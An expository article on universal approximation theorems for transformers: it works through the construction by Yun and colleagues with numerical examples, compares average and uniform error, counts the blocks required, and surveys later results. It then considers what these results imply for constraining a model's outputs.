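# Universal approximation by transformers and what it implies about controlling their outputs

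## Transformers, target functions and measures of error

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies large language models. A family of networks has the universal approximation property if, for every function in a stated class and every tolerance, some network in the family approximates the function to within that tolerance. Mathematicians proved this for simple networks in the late 1980s, and *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved it for transformers.

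If transformers can approximate any function as closely as desired, they can approximate one whose outputs always obey some rule. Whether a developer can therefore make a transformer's outputs obey that rule depends on what "closely" means in the approximation theorem, which functions the theorem covers, and whether the rule applies to the vectors inside the network or to the final text.

### The transformer block

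Text must be converted to numbers before a transformer can process it. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the procedure in pseudocode. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a finite vocabulary, mostly words and fragments of words such as "ing". A table assigns each vocabulary entry a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ was 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues. The vectors for a text of $n$ tokens form the columns of a $d \times n$ matrix $X$.

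This matrix passes through a stack of blocks, each of which takes in a $d \times n$ matrix and returns another. A block contains an attention layer, which moves information between columns, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each column by itself. Yun and colleagues write the attention layer as

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = X + \sum_{i=1}^{h} W_O^i W_V^i X \cdot \sigma\!\left[(W_K^i X)^T W_Q^i X\right].$$

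The sum runs over $h$ "heads", which work in parallel with separate weights. Within a head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn each column into a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of token $s$'s key with token $t$'s query is a score for how much $s$ should count when the layer updates $t$. The softmax function $\sigma$ exponentiates the scores for each $t$ and divides them by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head uses these weights to average the "value" vectors that $W_V$ produces, and $W_O$ maps the average back to $d$ numbers. The lone $X$ at the front is a residual connection, which makes the layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it.

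The feed-forward layer takes the result $A = \mathrm{Attn}(X)$ and computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(X) = A + W_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 A + b_1 \mathbf{1}^T) + b_2 \mathbf{1}^T,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and $\mathbf{1}^T$ is a row of ones that copies the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ into every column. All columns go through the same matrices here, and no column affects another. Tokens therefore interact only through the pairwise dot products in the attention layer, which is why it was not obvious that transformers could represent very much. Working models also rescale each column with a step called layer normalisation. Yun and colleagues leave this step out to simplify the analysis.

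A network of such blocks is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way, so $f(XP) = f(X)P$ for every permutation matrix $P$. Subtracting the average of all columns from each column is permutation equivariant, but shifting every column one place to the right is not. The attention formula shows why the network has this property. Replacing $X$ with $XP$ turns the score matrix $S$ into $P^T S P$. Softmax treats each column separately, so the weights become $P^T \sigma[S] P$. The product is then $W_V X P \cdot P^T \sigma[S] P$. Since $PP^T$ is the identity, this equals $W_V X \sigma[S] P$, which is the original result with its columns reordered.

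This is a serious defect for language, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would yield the same three vectors in a different order. The usual remedy is positional encoding, which adds a matrix $E$ with a different column for each position, so the network receives $X + E$. Vaswani and colleagues built $E$ from sines and cosines of different frequencies, and found that encodings learned in training gave nearly identical results.

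### From vectors to text

The last block outputs one column per token. A language model multiplies a column $e$ by an "unembedding" matrix $W_u$, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, and applies softmax to get $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u e)$, which contains a probability for every possible next token. Since exponentials are never zero, each probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so even a very unsuitable token has some chance of appearing.

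Models that write from left to right, such as the GPT series, also use a causal mask. In the attention layer they set a score to minus infinity wherever the key belongs to a later token than the query, so that column $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$ and can serve to predict token $t+1$. (The mask treats positions differently, so a masked block is no longer permutation equivariant. The block that Yun and colleagues analyse has no mask.)

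The program generates text in a loop. It computes $p$ from the last column, draws a token at random, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode draws each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. At $\tau = 0.5$ the three values above become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

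The word "output" can thus mean a matrix of vectors, a list of probabilities or a piece of text. Universal approximation theorems for transformers are mostly about the matrix, but people mostly want a chatbot to follow rules about its text, which is generated from the matrix through a long series of random draws.

### The classical theorem

The model for all later results is a theorem about feed-forward networks with a single hidden layer. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied sums of the form

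$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, s(y_j \cdot x + \theta_j),$$

where $x$ is a point of the unit cube $[0,1]^n$, each term is one hidden unit, and $s$ is a continuous "sigmoidal" function, meaning that it tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. He proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the cube and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a sum $G$ of this form with $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube.

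Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that $s$ need not be sigmoidal and can be any continuous, bounded and nonconstant function. He concluded that the approximating power comes more from the layered architecture than from the choice of $s$. Some condition on $s$ is still needed, because if $s$ is a polynomial of degree $d$, then $G$ is also a polynomial of degree at most $d$, however many units the network has. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, quote the modern form of the result, which is that a continuous $s$ works if and only if it is not a polynomial.

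The order of the quantifiers matters a great deal for control. Given a function $f$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a network that approximates $f$ to within $\varepsilon$. A different $f$, or a smaller $\varepsilon$ for the same $f$, may need a different network with many more units. The theorem therefore implies nothing about an already trained network. It also requires a complete $f$, with a value at every input, so it does not help someone who has a rule in mind but no function.

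Cybenko's proof also doesn't show how to find the network, because it runs by contradiction and never constructs the weights $\alpha_j$, $y_j$ or $\theta_j$. If the sums $G$ failed to come close to some continuous function, then by a standard result of functional analysis there would be a nonzero signed measure (a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube) against which every hidden unit integrates to zero. As the sigmoid gets steeper, a unit approaches the indicator of a half-space, so this measure would have to give zero to every half-space, but only the zero measure does that. Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and he suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Abbasi and Hooshmand's (2025) survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*,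 makes a similar point about transformers, that the guarantees are often existential and leave open whether training would find the network.

### What "close" means

Uniform error is the largest error over all inputs in the domain:

$$\|f - g\|_\infty = \sup_{x} \|f(x) - g(x)\|_\infty.$$

Average error, or $L^p$ error, raises the error to a power $p \geq 1$, integrates it over the domain and takes the $p$-th root:

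$$\|f - g\|_p = \left(\int \|f(x) - g(x)\|_p^p \, dx\right)^{1/p}.$$

The uniform error and the average error can differ greatly. Suppose the target is zero everywhere on $[0,1]$ and the network's output is also zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.001. The uniform error is 1, while the average error for $p = 1$ is the area of the spike, 0.0005. On a domain of finite volume, a small uniform error guarantees a small average error, but the spike shows that the converse is false.

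Hornik says the choice between uniform and average error depends on the application. Uniform error is appropriate when the network has to do well on all inputs. Average error is appropriate when inputs arrive at random and only typical performance matters, so his version gives more weight to likely inputs. The literature on transformers sometimes conflates the two. Abbasi and Hooshmand define universality by uniform error and present the founding theorem of Yun and colleagues as a result of that kind, but the theorem bounds only the average error. This difference matters a lot for a rule that admits no exceptions, because a small average error still allows large errors on some inputs.

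Two conditions on the target recur in these theorems. The first is continuity, which means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Squaring a number is continuous, but a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is not. Classification involves such jumps, and for these targets Cybenko could show only that the volume of misclassified inputs can be made as small as desired, with no guarantee about where those inputs lie. Continuity is less restrictive for text because there are finitely many prompts of a given length, and if their matrices are all different, some continuous function takes any chosen values at those points.

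The other condition is that the domain is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The interval $[0,1]$ is compact and the whole number line is not. Boundedness matters because each of Cybenko's sums levels off far from zero, so it cannot follow a sine wave along the entire line with a uniform error below 1. An example of Hornik's shows why closedness matters too. Its domain is the inputs between −1 and 1 except 0, and its target is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The target is continuous on this domain because the jump falls at the missing point. A network that is continuous on the whole line cannot jump at 0, so its uniform error is at least 1/2.

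### Rules as sets of outputs

A precise way to state a constraint is to define the set $K$ of all outputs that satisfy it. A network $f$ then satisfies the constraint if and only if $f(x)$ lies in $K$ for every input $x$. *Universal Approximation Under Constraints is Possible with Transformers* (Kratsios, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses this formulation, with examples ranging from whole-number solutions in planning problems to the solvency requirements that regulators impose on banks.

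For a language model, the simplest example is the set $K$ of probability vectors, which are lists of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For $m = 2$, $K$ contains (0.7, 0.3) but not (0.7, 0.31), whose sum is 1.01. The output of a final softmax layer is in $K$ whatever the weights are, so no training is needed to meet this constraint.

JSON is a format in which programs exchange data. Under TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a text is valid JSON if its characters strictly fit a fixed grammar. The text {"age": 7} is in $K$, but removing one character, the closing brace, puts it outside. A program can decide membership from the text alone.

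The permitted outputs often depend on the input, so the set is written $K(x)$. In a numerical example from Min and Azizan, the first of two outputs must be at least $x$ times the second. At $x = 1$, the pair (4, 4) is allowed but (3, 5) is not.

Truthful answers also need a set of this kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide the plausible responses to each prompt into valid ones and errors. For a question about somebody's birthday, the valid responses are the correct date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and requested an answer only if it was known, three attempts produced three different dates, none in the right season. All three responses were correctly formatted but outside $K(x)$. Unlike the grammar of JSON, this set depends on facts that appear in neither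 the prompt nor the response, so writing it down for every $x$ would require knowing all the answers.

### Constraining and steering

"Controlling" a model's outputs can mean constraining them or steering them. Constraining a model means ensuring that, for every input $x$, the output lies in an allowed set $K(x)$. Steering a model means finding, for each desired output $y$, just one input, such as a prompt, that makes the model produce $y$. Steering usually takes the weights as given, whereas a universal approximation theorem allows them to be chosen.

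A model that satisfies a constraint on its outputs may not be steerable, and vice versa. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never states a falsehood because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. No prompt can get a correct answer from it on a subject missing from the database. By contrast, a model that can produce any text, given a suitable prompt, is as steerable as possible, but if users may enter any prompt, it violates every rule that forbids at least one text.

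## The theorem of Yun and colleagues and its proof

Universal approximation theory for transformers began with two theorems that Yun and colleagues posted in December 2019 and presented at ICLR in 2020. The first covers permutation equivariant functions, and the second covers all continuous functions on a compact domain but requires the network to have positional encodings.

### The two theorems

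Let $\mathcal{T}^{h,m,r}$ be the set of networks that stack any finite number of blocks, each with $h$ heads of size $m$ and a feed-forward layer with $r$ hidden units. The size of a head is the number of rows in $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so in a head of size 1 every query, key and value is a single number.

Theorem 2 in the paper applies to any continuous, permutation equivariant function $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^{d \times n}$ to itself with compact support, meaning that $f$ is zero outside some bounded region. For every such $f$, every $p$ with $1 \leq p < \infty$, and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a network $g$ in $\mathcal{T}^{2,1,4}$ whose $L^p$ error $\|f - g\|_p$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

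Theorem 3 drops the symmetry requirement, so $f$ can be any continuous function from a compact domain in $\mathbb{R}^{d \times n}$ to $\mathbb{R}^{d \times n}$. The approximating network computes $g(X + E)$, where $g$ again belongs to $\mathcal{T}^{2,1,4}$. The positional encoding $E$ is a trainable matrix, so its entries can be chosen along with the weights. The error is again the $L^p$ error over the domain.

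Both theorems fix the sequence length $n$, and in both only the number of blocks grows with the difficulty of the target. Each block has two heads of size 1 and four hidden units, which makes $17d + 4$ weights, or 8,708 when $d = 512$. By comparison, a block in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads of size 64, 2,048 hidden units and about 3.1 million weights.

Yun and colleagues found the result surprising because the columns share so many weights. An ordinary network would flatten $X$ into a list of $dn$ numbers and could give each number its own weights. A transformer block applies the same weights to every column and compares columns only two at a time, yet the target may depend on all $n$ tokens jointly, in any continuous way. The proof has to show that a long enough stack of pairwise comparisons can combine information from the whole sequence.

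### From a function to a table

Suppose the region of interest is the cube $[0,1]^{d \times n}$. Cutting each coordinate into intervals of width $\delta$ divides the cube into $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ cells. A continuous function on a compact set varies little over short distances, so for small enough $\delta$ the target function $f$ is nearly constant within each cell. The proof replaces $f$ with a function that is exactly constant on each cell, which amounts to a table with one $d \times n$ output matrix per cell.

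With one-dimensional tokens, two tokens per sequence and $\delta = 1/4$, the cube is a square with 16 cells. The input $[0.3, 0.6]$ lies in the cell whose lowest corner is $[0.25, 0.5]$. The network has to identify the cell containing an input and then output the entry for that cell.

To simplify the construction, Yun and colleagues first build the network from idealised parts. They replace softmax with hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest score. They replace ReLU with functions that have up to three straight pieces, at least one of them constant, and that may jump between pieces. At the end they convert the network back to softmax and ReLU.

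Feed-forward layers round the input, and each layer handles one interval of one coordinate. If the coordinate's value $t$ is between $k\delta$ and $(k+1)\delta$, the layer subtracts $t - k\delta$; otherwise it changes nothing. This takes $d/\delta$ layers, and $d$ more mark entries outside the cube by making them negative. In the small example, five layers turn $[0.3, 0.6]$ into $[0.25, 0.5]$.

The feed-forward layers cannot look up the answer yet, because they process each column separately. They would give the token 0.25 the same output in $[0.25, 0.5]$ as in $[0.25, 0.75]$, although the table may list different outputs for it. The network must first encode the context in each column.

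### Contextual mapping

A contextual mapping is a map $q$ that gives each token in a sequence a number, such that the $n$ numbers within a sequence are all different and two sequences share no numbers unless one is a reordering of the other. The word "dog" therefore gets one number in "dog bites man" and another in "dog bites postman", and anyone who knows the map can recover both the word and the other words in the sequence from the number alone.

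Yun and colleagues build a contextual mapping out of attention layers. A head of size 1 turns each rounded column $Z_{:,j}$ into a single number $z_j = u^T Z_{:,j}$, where $u = (1, \delta^{-1}, \delta^{-2}, \ldots)$. Different columns get different numbers because the entries of a column act like the digits of a number. With $\delta = 1/4$, the column $(0.25, 0.5)$ becomes $0.25 + 4 \times 0.5 = 2.25$.

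The head also subtracts an offset $b$ from the query (a bias term, which the formula for the attention layer given earlier leaves out). The score of key $k$ for query $j$ is then $z_k (z_j - b)$. If $z_j$ is above $b$, the largest $z_k$ gets the highest score and hardmax picks it out. If $z_j$ is below $b$, the sign flips and hardmax picks the smallest. Subtracting the output of a second head with a higher offset $b'$ gives

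$$\begin{cases} \max_k z_k - \min_k z_k & \text{if } b < z_j < b', \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Two heads of size 1 are therefore enough. The layer multiplies the difference by $\delta^{-d}$ and adds it to the first coordinate of column $j$, so $z_j$ moves by that amount. Yun and colleagues call this operation a selective shift because it moves only columns whose number lies between the two offsets. They use one layer for each of the $\delta^{-d}$ possible rounded tokens, in order from the lowest number to the highest. A final layer adds $\delta^{-(n+1)d} \max_k z_k$ to every column.

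In the example the multipliers are 4 for the selective shifts and $4^3 = 64$ for the last layer. Start from $[0.25, 0.5]$.

- The layer for the value 0 finds no such token and changes nothing.
- The layer for 0.25 adds $4 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 1$ to the first token, which gives $[1.25, 0.5]$.
- The layer for 0.5 adds $4 \times (1.25 - 0.5) = 3$ to the second token, which gives $[1.25, 3.5]$.
- The layer for 0.75 has nothing to do.
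- The last layer adds $64 \times 3.5 = 224$ to both, which gives $[225.25, 227.5]$.

The order matters. Once the first token has jumped over the second, it is the new maximum, so the size of the second jump depends on the first. The input $[0, 0.25]$ also contains the token 0.25, but here it is the larger of the two. It goes to $[1, 0.25]$, then $[1, 3.25]$, and the last layer adds 208 to produce $[209, 211.25]$. The token 0.25 has thus become 225.25 in one context and 211.25 in the other. Up to reordering there are six sequences of two different tokens, and their twelve numbers are all different:

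| Rounded tokens | After the selective shifts | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 | 1, 3.25 | 209, 211.25 |
| 0, 0.5 | 2, 6.5 | 418, 422.5 |
| 0, 0.75 | 3, 9.75 | 627, 633.75 |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 1.25, 3.5 | 225.25, 227.5 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 2.25, 6.75 | 434.25, 438.75 |
| 0.5, 0.75 | 1.5, 3.75 | 241.5, 243.75 |

With two tokens, the middle column would be enough. With three, the last layer is necessary because the new value of the first token to move depends only on the smallest and largest values, not on the value between them. For example, the token 0 moves to 3 in both $[0, 0.25, 0.75]$ and $[0, 0.5, 0.75]$. But the largest tokens end up at 42.75 and 39.75, respectively, so adding 256 times the maximum sends the two 3s to different values, 10,947 and 10,179.

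The numbers can also be decoded by hand. For one-dimensional tokens, every shift is a whole number, so the fractional part is still the original token, and the largest shifted number determines all the others, as So (2020) points out in *Transformers are universal approximators*. The fractional part of 225.25 gives the token 0.25. The largest shifted number must be 3.5, since $64 \times 3.5$ is the only suitable multiple just below 225.25, and the fractional part of 3.5 gives the other token, 0.5.

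Real language models separate their inputs too, though nobody designs them to. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard left-to-right model, with random initial weights and any finite number of gradient steps, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights (one that agrees locally with its power series). Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. They then show that gradient descent cannot map a positive volume of weights onto a set of volume zero, so the result still holds after training. In billions of comparisons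 on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

Their theorem requires a smooth activation function such as GELU, so it does not apply to the ReLU blocks of Yun and colleagues. It also guarantees only that the vectors differ, without the minimum gap that a lookup needs. Still, it suggests that transformers tell sequences apart almost by default, and that the hard part is attaching the right output to each.

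### Lookup, and the return to softmax

Once attention has given every token its number, feed-forward layers replace the numbers with the required outputs. If the table entry for the cell at $[0.25, 0.5]$ is $[7, -2]$, one feed-forward unit turns any column containing 225.25 into 7, and another turns any column containing 227.5 into −2. All columns can go through the same weights because the number in each column encodes its context. For the reordered input $[0.5, 0.25]$, the numbers appear in reverse order and the output is $[-2, 7]$, as permutation equivariance requires. The small example needs twelve such replacements.

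The last step is to remove the idealised parts. Multiplying all scores by a constant $\lambda$ brings softmax closer to hardmax, and in the limit of infinite $\lambda$ they agree wherever the highest score is unique. $\lambda$ must be large because the scores are close together. In the first shift above, with offsets at 0.125 and 0.375, the two scores in each head differ by only 0.03125. With $\lambda = 1$, the softmax weights are almost equal, and the first token moves by 0.016 instead of 1. With $\lambda = 100$ it moves by 0.92, and with $\lambda = 1000$ the shift is correct to more than ten decimal places.

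He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, point out that large constants make the weight matrices extremely large, which also greatly increases the factor by which a layer can magnify a small change in its input. Using softmax to approximate hardmax is also why the construction has a long chain of attention layers. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, proved that one layer of hardmax attention cannot be a contextual mapping but one layer of softmax attention can, although the gap they guarantee between the numbers it outputs is exponentially small.

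In the feed-forward layers, four ReLU units can approximate each idealised activation function as closely as desired by replacing its jumps with steep ramps. This is the reason for the 4 in $\mathcal{T}^{2,1,4}$.

### Where the construction permits errors

At every point well inside a cell whose tokens are all different, the network's output is very nearly the table entry, which differs from $f$ by no more than $f$ varies within the cell. A finer grid makes this difference as small as one likes.

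Cells in which two tokens coincide behave differently. For $[0.25, 0.25]$ in the small example, the maximum equals the minimum, so no selective shift moves either token, and the last layer sends both to 16.25. The four cells of this kind produce the numbers 0, 16.25, 32.5 and 48.75, all far below the smallest legitimate number, 209. Yun and colleagues designed the lookup to output zero for anything outside the legitimate range, so the network outputs zero on these cells whatever the target is. Even if the target copies its input, the network for Theorem 2 turns $[0.6, 0.6]$ into $[0, 0]$, and refining the grid does not change this.

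The proof still works because such cells have a small total volume. With one-dimensional tokens and $n = 2$, they fill a fraction $\delta$ of the square, which is a quarter in the example and a hundredth for $\delta = 0.01$. In general the fraction is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)\delta^d$, and Yun and colleagues bound the resulting $L^p$ error by a constant times $\delta^{d/p}$. For $d = 1$, making the grid a hundred times finer divides this bound by 100 if $p = 1$, by 10 if $p = 2$, and only by 1.6 if $p = 10$. The improvement vanishes as $p$ tends to infinity, where the $L^p$ error becomes the uniform error. Without positional encodings, these cells also contain much ordinary text despite their small volume. Equal words then have equal vectors, so every sentence that uses "the" twice falls in one of these cells.

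Positional encodings solve the problem. For Theorem 3, Yun and colleagues let every row of $E$ be $0, 1, \ldots, n-1$, so the first column of $X + E$ has entries between 0 and 1, the second between 1 and 2, and so on, and no two columns can coincide. The input $[0.3, 0.3]$ becomes $[0.3, 1.3]$, which rounds to $[0.25, 1.25]$, and the network looks it up like any other. The encodings also distinguish reorderings of the same tokens. For example, $[0.25, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 0.25]$ become $[0.25, 1.5]$ and $[0.5, 1.25]$, which are different sets of tokens with separate entries in the table, so the target no longer has to be permutation equivariant.

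Neither version is reliable at the boundaries between cells. The finished network is continuous and cannot jump from one table entry to the next, so the rounding is incomplete in a thin strip along each boundary. Outputs in this strip can be far from both neighbouring entries. Suppose that in the two-token example the first token stays at 0.25 while the second rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The number in the first column goes from 225.25 to 434.25 continuously, so it passes through 241.5, which is the number for the token 0.5 in the sequence $[0.5, 0.75]$. At that point the lookup returns an output meant for a different sequence, even if the target hardly changes as the second token rises.

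Steeper ramps make the strips thinner but do not remove them, and in high dimensions the strips must be very thin. If they take up 1% of each coordinate's range, then with ten coordinates 9.6% of inputs have at least one coordinate in a strip, and with the 5,120 coordinates of ten 512-dimensional tokens nearly all inputs do. The newer proof by He and colleagues follows the same basic plan. They leave explicit gaps between the cells, show only that the rounding stage stays bounded there, and make the gaps so narrow that their volume is negligible.

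### The number of blocks

Rounding takes about $d/\delta$ layers and the contextual mapping about $\delta^{-d}$, but the lookup outweighs both. There are $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ cells. Permutation equivariance makes the $n!$ reorderings of a sequence share their entries, and each sequence contains $n$ tokens, so the number of blocks for Theorem 2 is of order

$$\frac{n\,(1/\delta)^{dn}}{n!}.$$

Theorem 3 has no symmetry to exploit, so its construction uses on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ blocks. For $d = 1$, $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the formulas give about 28,000 blocks with the symmetry and $10^{11}$ without it.

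The saving is less impressive than it looks. With ten levels and ten tokens, only one combination has all its tokens different, and its reorderings fill 0.036% of the cube. The network for Theorem 2 would output zero on the rest. Reducing the share of cells with repeated tokens to 1% takes a grid of about 4,500 levels, for which the formula gives roughly $10^{31}$ blocks. The $10^{11}$ blocks for Theorem 3 give a network that covers every cell. With ten 512-dimensional tokens and $\delta = 0.1$, the number of blocks from either formula has more than 5,000 digits, whereas the encoder of Vaswani and colleagues has six blocks.

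Yun and colleagues argue that no construction could avoid this if the target is assumed only to be continuous. The values of such a function in one cell give almost no information about its values in distant cells, so the network has to store a separate set of real numbers for each cell. Each block in their construction has a number of weights proportional to $d$, so the total number of weights is proportional to the number of entries in the table. In this sense they call the construction optimal.

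The argument assumes that each stored number takes up about one weight. Whether that is necessary depends on how the weights may vary with the target. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) settled the question for feed-forward networks. If a small change in the target must cause only a small change in the weights, then a function of $\nu$ variables requires about one weight per cell, or $(1/\delta)^{\nu}$ in all. Without that condition, very deep networks need only about $(1/\delta)^{\nu/2}$ weights, because the successive digits of a single weight can encode the values for many cells. This is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. For ten variables and $\delta = 0.1$, it reduces the number of weights from about $10^{10}$ to about $10^5$.

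Transformers can likewise reproduce a table with far fewer parameters than it has entries. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) considered $N$ sequences of $n$ tokens with a label on every token. They showed that about $\sqrt{nN}$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to reproduce all the labels if the labels come from a finite list and different tokens are at least some minimum distance apart. For the $10^{10}$ cells of the ten-token example, that is roughly 316,000 parameters, compared with $10^{11}$ table entries. But each parameter needs about 316,000 bits of precision, so the total is still about $10^{11}$ bits. No method can reduce that total by much, because there are $2^{nN}$ ways to put a yes-or-no label on $nN$ distinct tokens, and each requires a different setting of the network's parameters.

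Kajitsuka and Sato also showed that a transformer needs about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, almost regardless of sequence length, to identify $N$ sequences and label just the last token of each. A single attention layer that only averages is enough for this. The extra factor of $\sqrt{n}$ appears when every token has its own label, and they traced it to the feed-forward layers that turn context into labels. They proved that this factor is unavoidable for hardmax attention and left the softmax case open.

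A target that is smoother than the worst continuous function might need a smaller transformer. The values of a Hölder function at two points $x$ and $y$ differ by at most a constant times $\|x - y\|^{\alpha}$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the function has a bounded slope. Let $d_0 = dn$ be the total number of input coordinates. He and colleagues proved that for every Hölder target, some transformer with at most about $\varepsilon^{-d_0/\alpha}$ blocks of fixed width comes within $\varepsilon$ of it in the $L^2$ norm. The transformer can also be wider and have fewer blocks, since only the product of depth and width matters in their construction.

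They derived the lower bound from the VC dimension of a family of networks, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. A family that approximates all Hölder functions to within $\varepsilon$ must be able to label about $\varepsilon^{-d_0/\alpha}$ points in every pattern. But the VC dimension of the transformers in their construction grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of blocks, so these transformers need at least about $\varepsilon^{-d_0/(4\alpha)}$ blocks. The true exponent lies between the exponents in the upper and lower bounds.

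Both bounds are exponential in the number of coordinates, so bounding the slope does not make the general case practical. Even by the lower bound with $\alpha = 1$, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of blocks by $2^{d_0/4}$. For ten tokens of 512 numbers each, that factor is $2^{1280}$. A developer who wants a particular continuous behaviour can therefore count on a network of practical size only if the behaviour has more structure than a bounded slope provides.

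## Versions of the theorem for other architectures, depths and sequence lengths

Yun and colleagues proved their theorem for a deep stack of blocks in which every token attends to every other, with a fixed sequence length and error measured on average. Later proofs remove each of these conditions. The requirement that the network receive positions as part of its input, and not only through the attention scores, had looked like a detail but turned out to matter more.

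### Sparse attention

Full attention compares all pairs of tokens, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires ten billion scores per head. Sparse attention lets each token attend to only a few others and relies on depth to spread information. For example, if tokens attend only to themselves and their immediate neighbours, the first token can influence the last after $n-1$ layers.

Yun and a partly different group extended the universality theorem to sparse attention in 2020, according to *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The title of the 2020 paper, *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, indicates that the number of connections can grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. Sparse models may need more layers, however. Kajitsuka and Sato cite a proof by Zaheer and others that on certain problems the number of layers in a sparse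 transformer must grow with the input.

### A single attention layer

A single layer of hardmax attention discards too much of the context to be a contextual mapping. When tokens are one-dimensional, a hardmax head can return only the largest token, the smallest or, if all scores tie, the average. These are 6, 1 and 3.5 in both $[1, 2, 5, 6]$ and $[1, 3, 4, 6]$, so one hardmax layer cannot map the token 6 to different values in the two sequences, however many heads it has.

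Softmax weights depend on every token. If the scores equal the tokens themselves, the weighted average is 5.659 for the first sequence and 5.619 for the second. This average is the Boltzmann operator,

$$\mathrm{boltz}(a) = \frac{\sum_j a_j e^{a_j}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

Kajitsuka and Sato proved that the softmax-weighted average of the scores separates different sets of scores if any two distinct scores differ by more than $2 \log n + 3$. Making softmax more like hardmax can bring these averages closer together. Multiplying the scores by ten reduces the difference between the two averages above from 0.04 to 0.00005.

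The universal network of Kajitsuka and Sato has a single attention layer between two feed-forward layers. One head is enough, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ can all have rank 1, so each reduces a token to a single number. The feed-forward layers must be larger instead, because they still store the whole table of outputs. The construction uses about $2dnN$ parameters to reproduce the labels of $N$ sequences of $n$ tokens. The theorem again bounds only the average error, and the target must be permutation equivariant unless the network has positional encodings.

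They also trained rank-1 transformers on CoNLL-2003, a data set for labelling names in news text. A one-layer version reached 98.7% accuracy on its training data after 800 epochs, but versions with three and six layers learned faster. They conjecture that extra layers mainly speed up training.

### From average to uniform error

In *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025) bounded the uniform error for Hölder targets. The output can be far off in the thin strips between grid cells, so they adapted a technique used for feed-forward networks. It evaluates an approximation at three slightly shifted copies of the input and takes the middle value. If the strips are narrow enough, at most one copy falls in a strip, so the middle value is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two good values.

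The network has to repeat this for every coordinate, which triples the number of copies each time. For $n$ tokens of $d$ numbers, the construction has $3^{dn}$ heads and $2 + 2dn$ layers, whereas one head and two layers suffice if only the average error has to be small. It uses nine heads and six layers for two one-dimensional tokens, but for ten 512-dimensional tokens the number of heads has 2,443 digits. A guarantee for every input is therefore possible in principle, but this construction is far too large to build for inputs of realistic size.

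### Where position enters the network

The transformers in the 2019 theorem add a positional encoding to the input. Many later models instead add position to the attention scores, replacing $\sigma[S]$ with $\sigma[S + B]$, where the entries of $B$ depend on the distance between two tokens. The language model T5, for example, learns one number for each distance. *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that such transformers are not universal at any depth or width.

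The proof uses an input of $n$ identical tokens $v$. Each head averages $n$ copies of $W_V v$ with weights that add up to 1, so the result is $W_V v$ regardless of how $B$ changes the weights. The residual connection adds $v$ to every column and the feed-forward layer applies the same map to each, so the columns are still identical after any number of blocks.

Now let the target be the constant function $(2M, 0, \ldots, 0)$, for one-dimensional tokens and some large $M$. On an input of zeros the network outputs $(c, \ldots, c)$ for some $c$, and its squared error is

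$$(2M - c)^2 + (n-1)c^2 \;\geq\; 4M^2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right) \;>\; M^2.$$

The uniform error therefore exceeds $M$, and $M$ can be as large as one likes.

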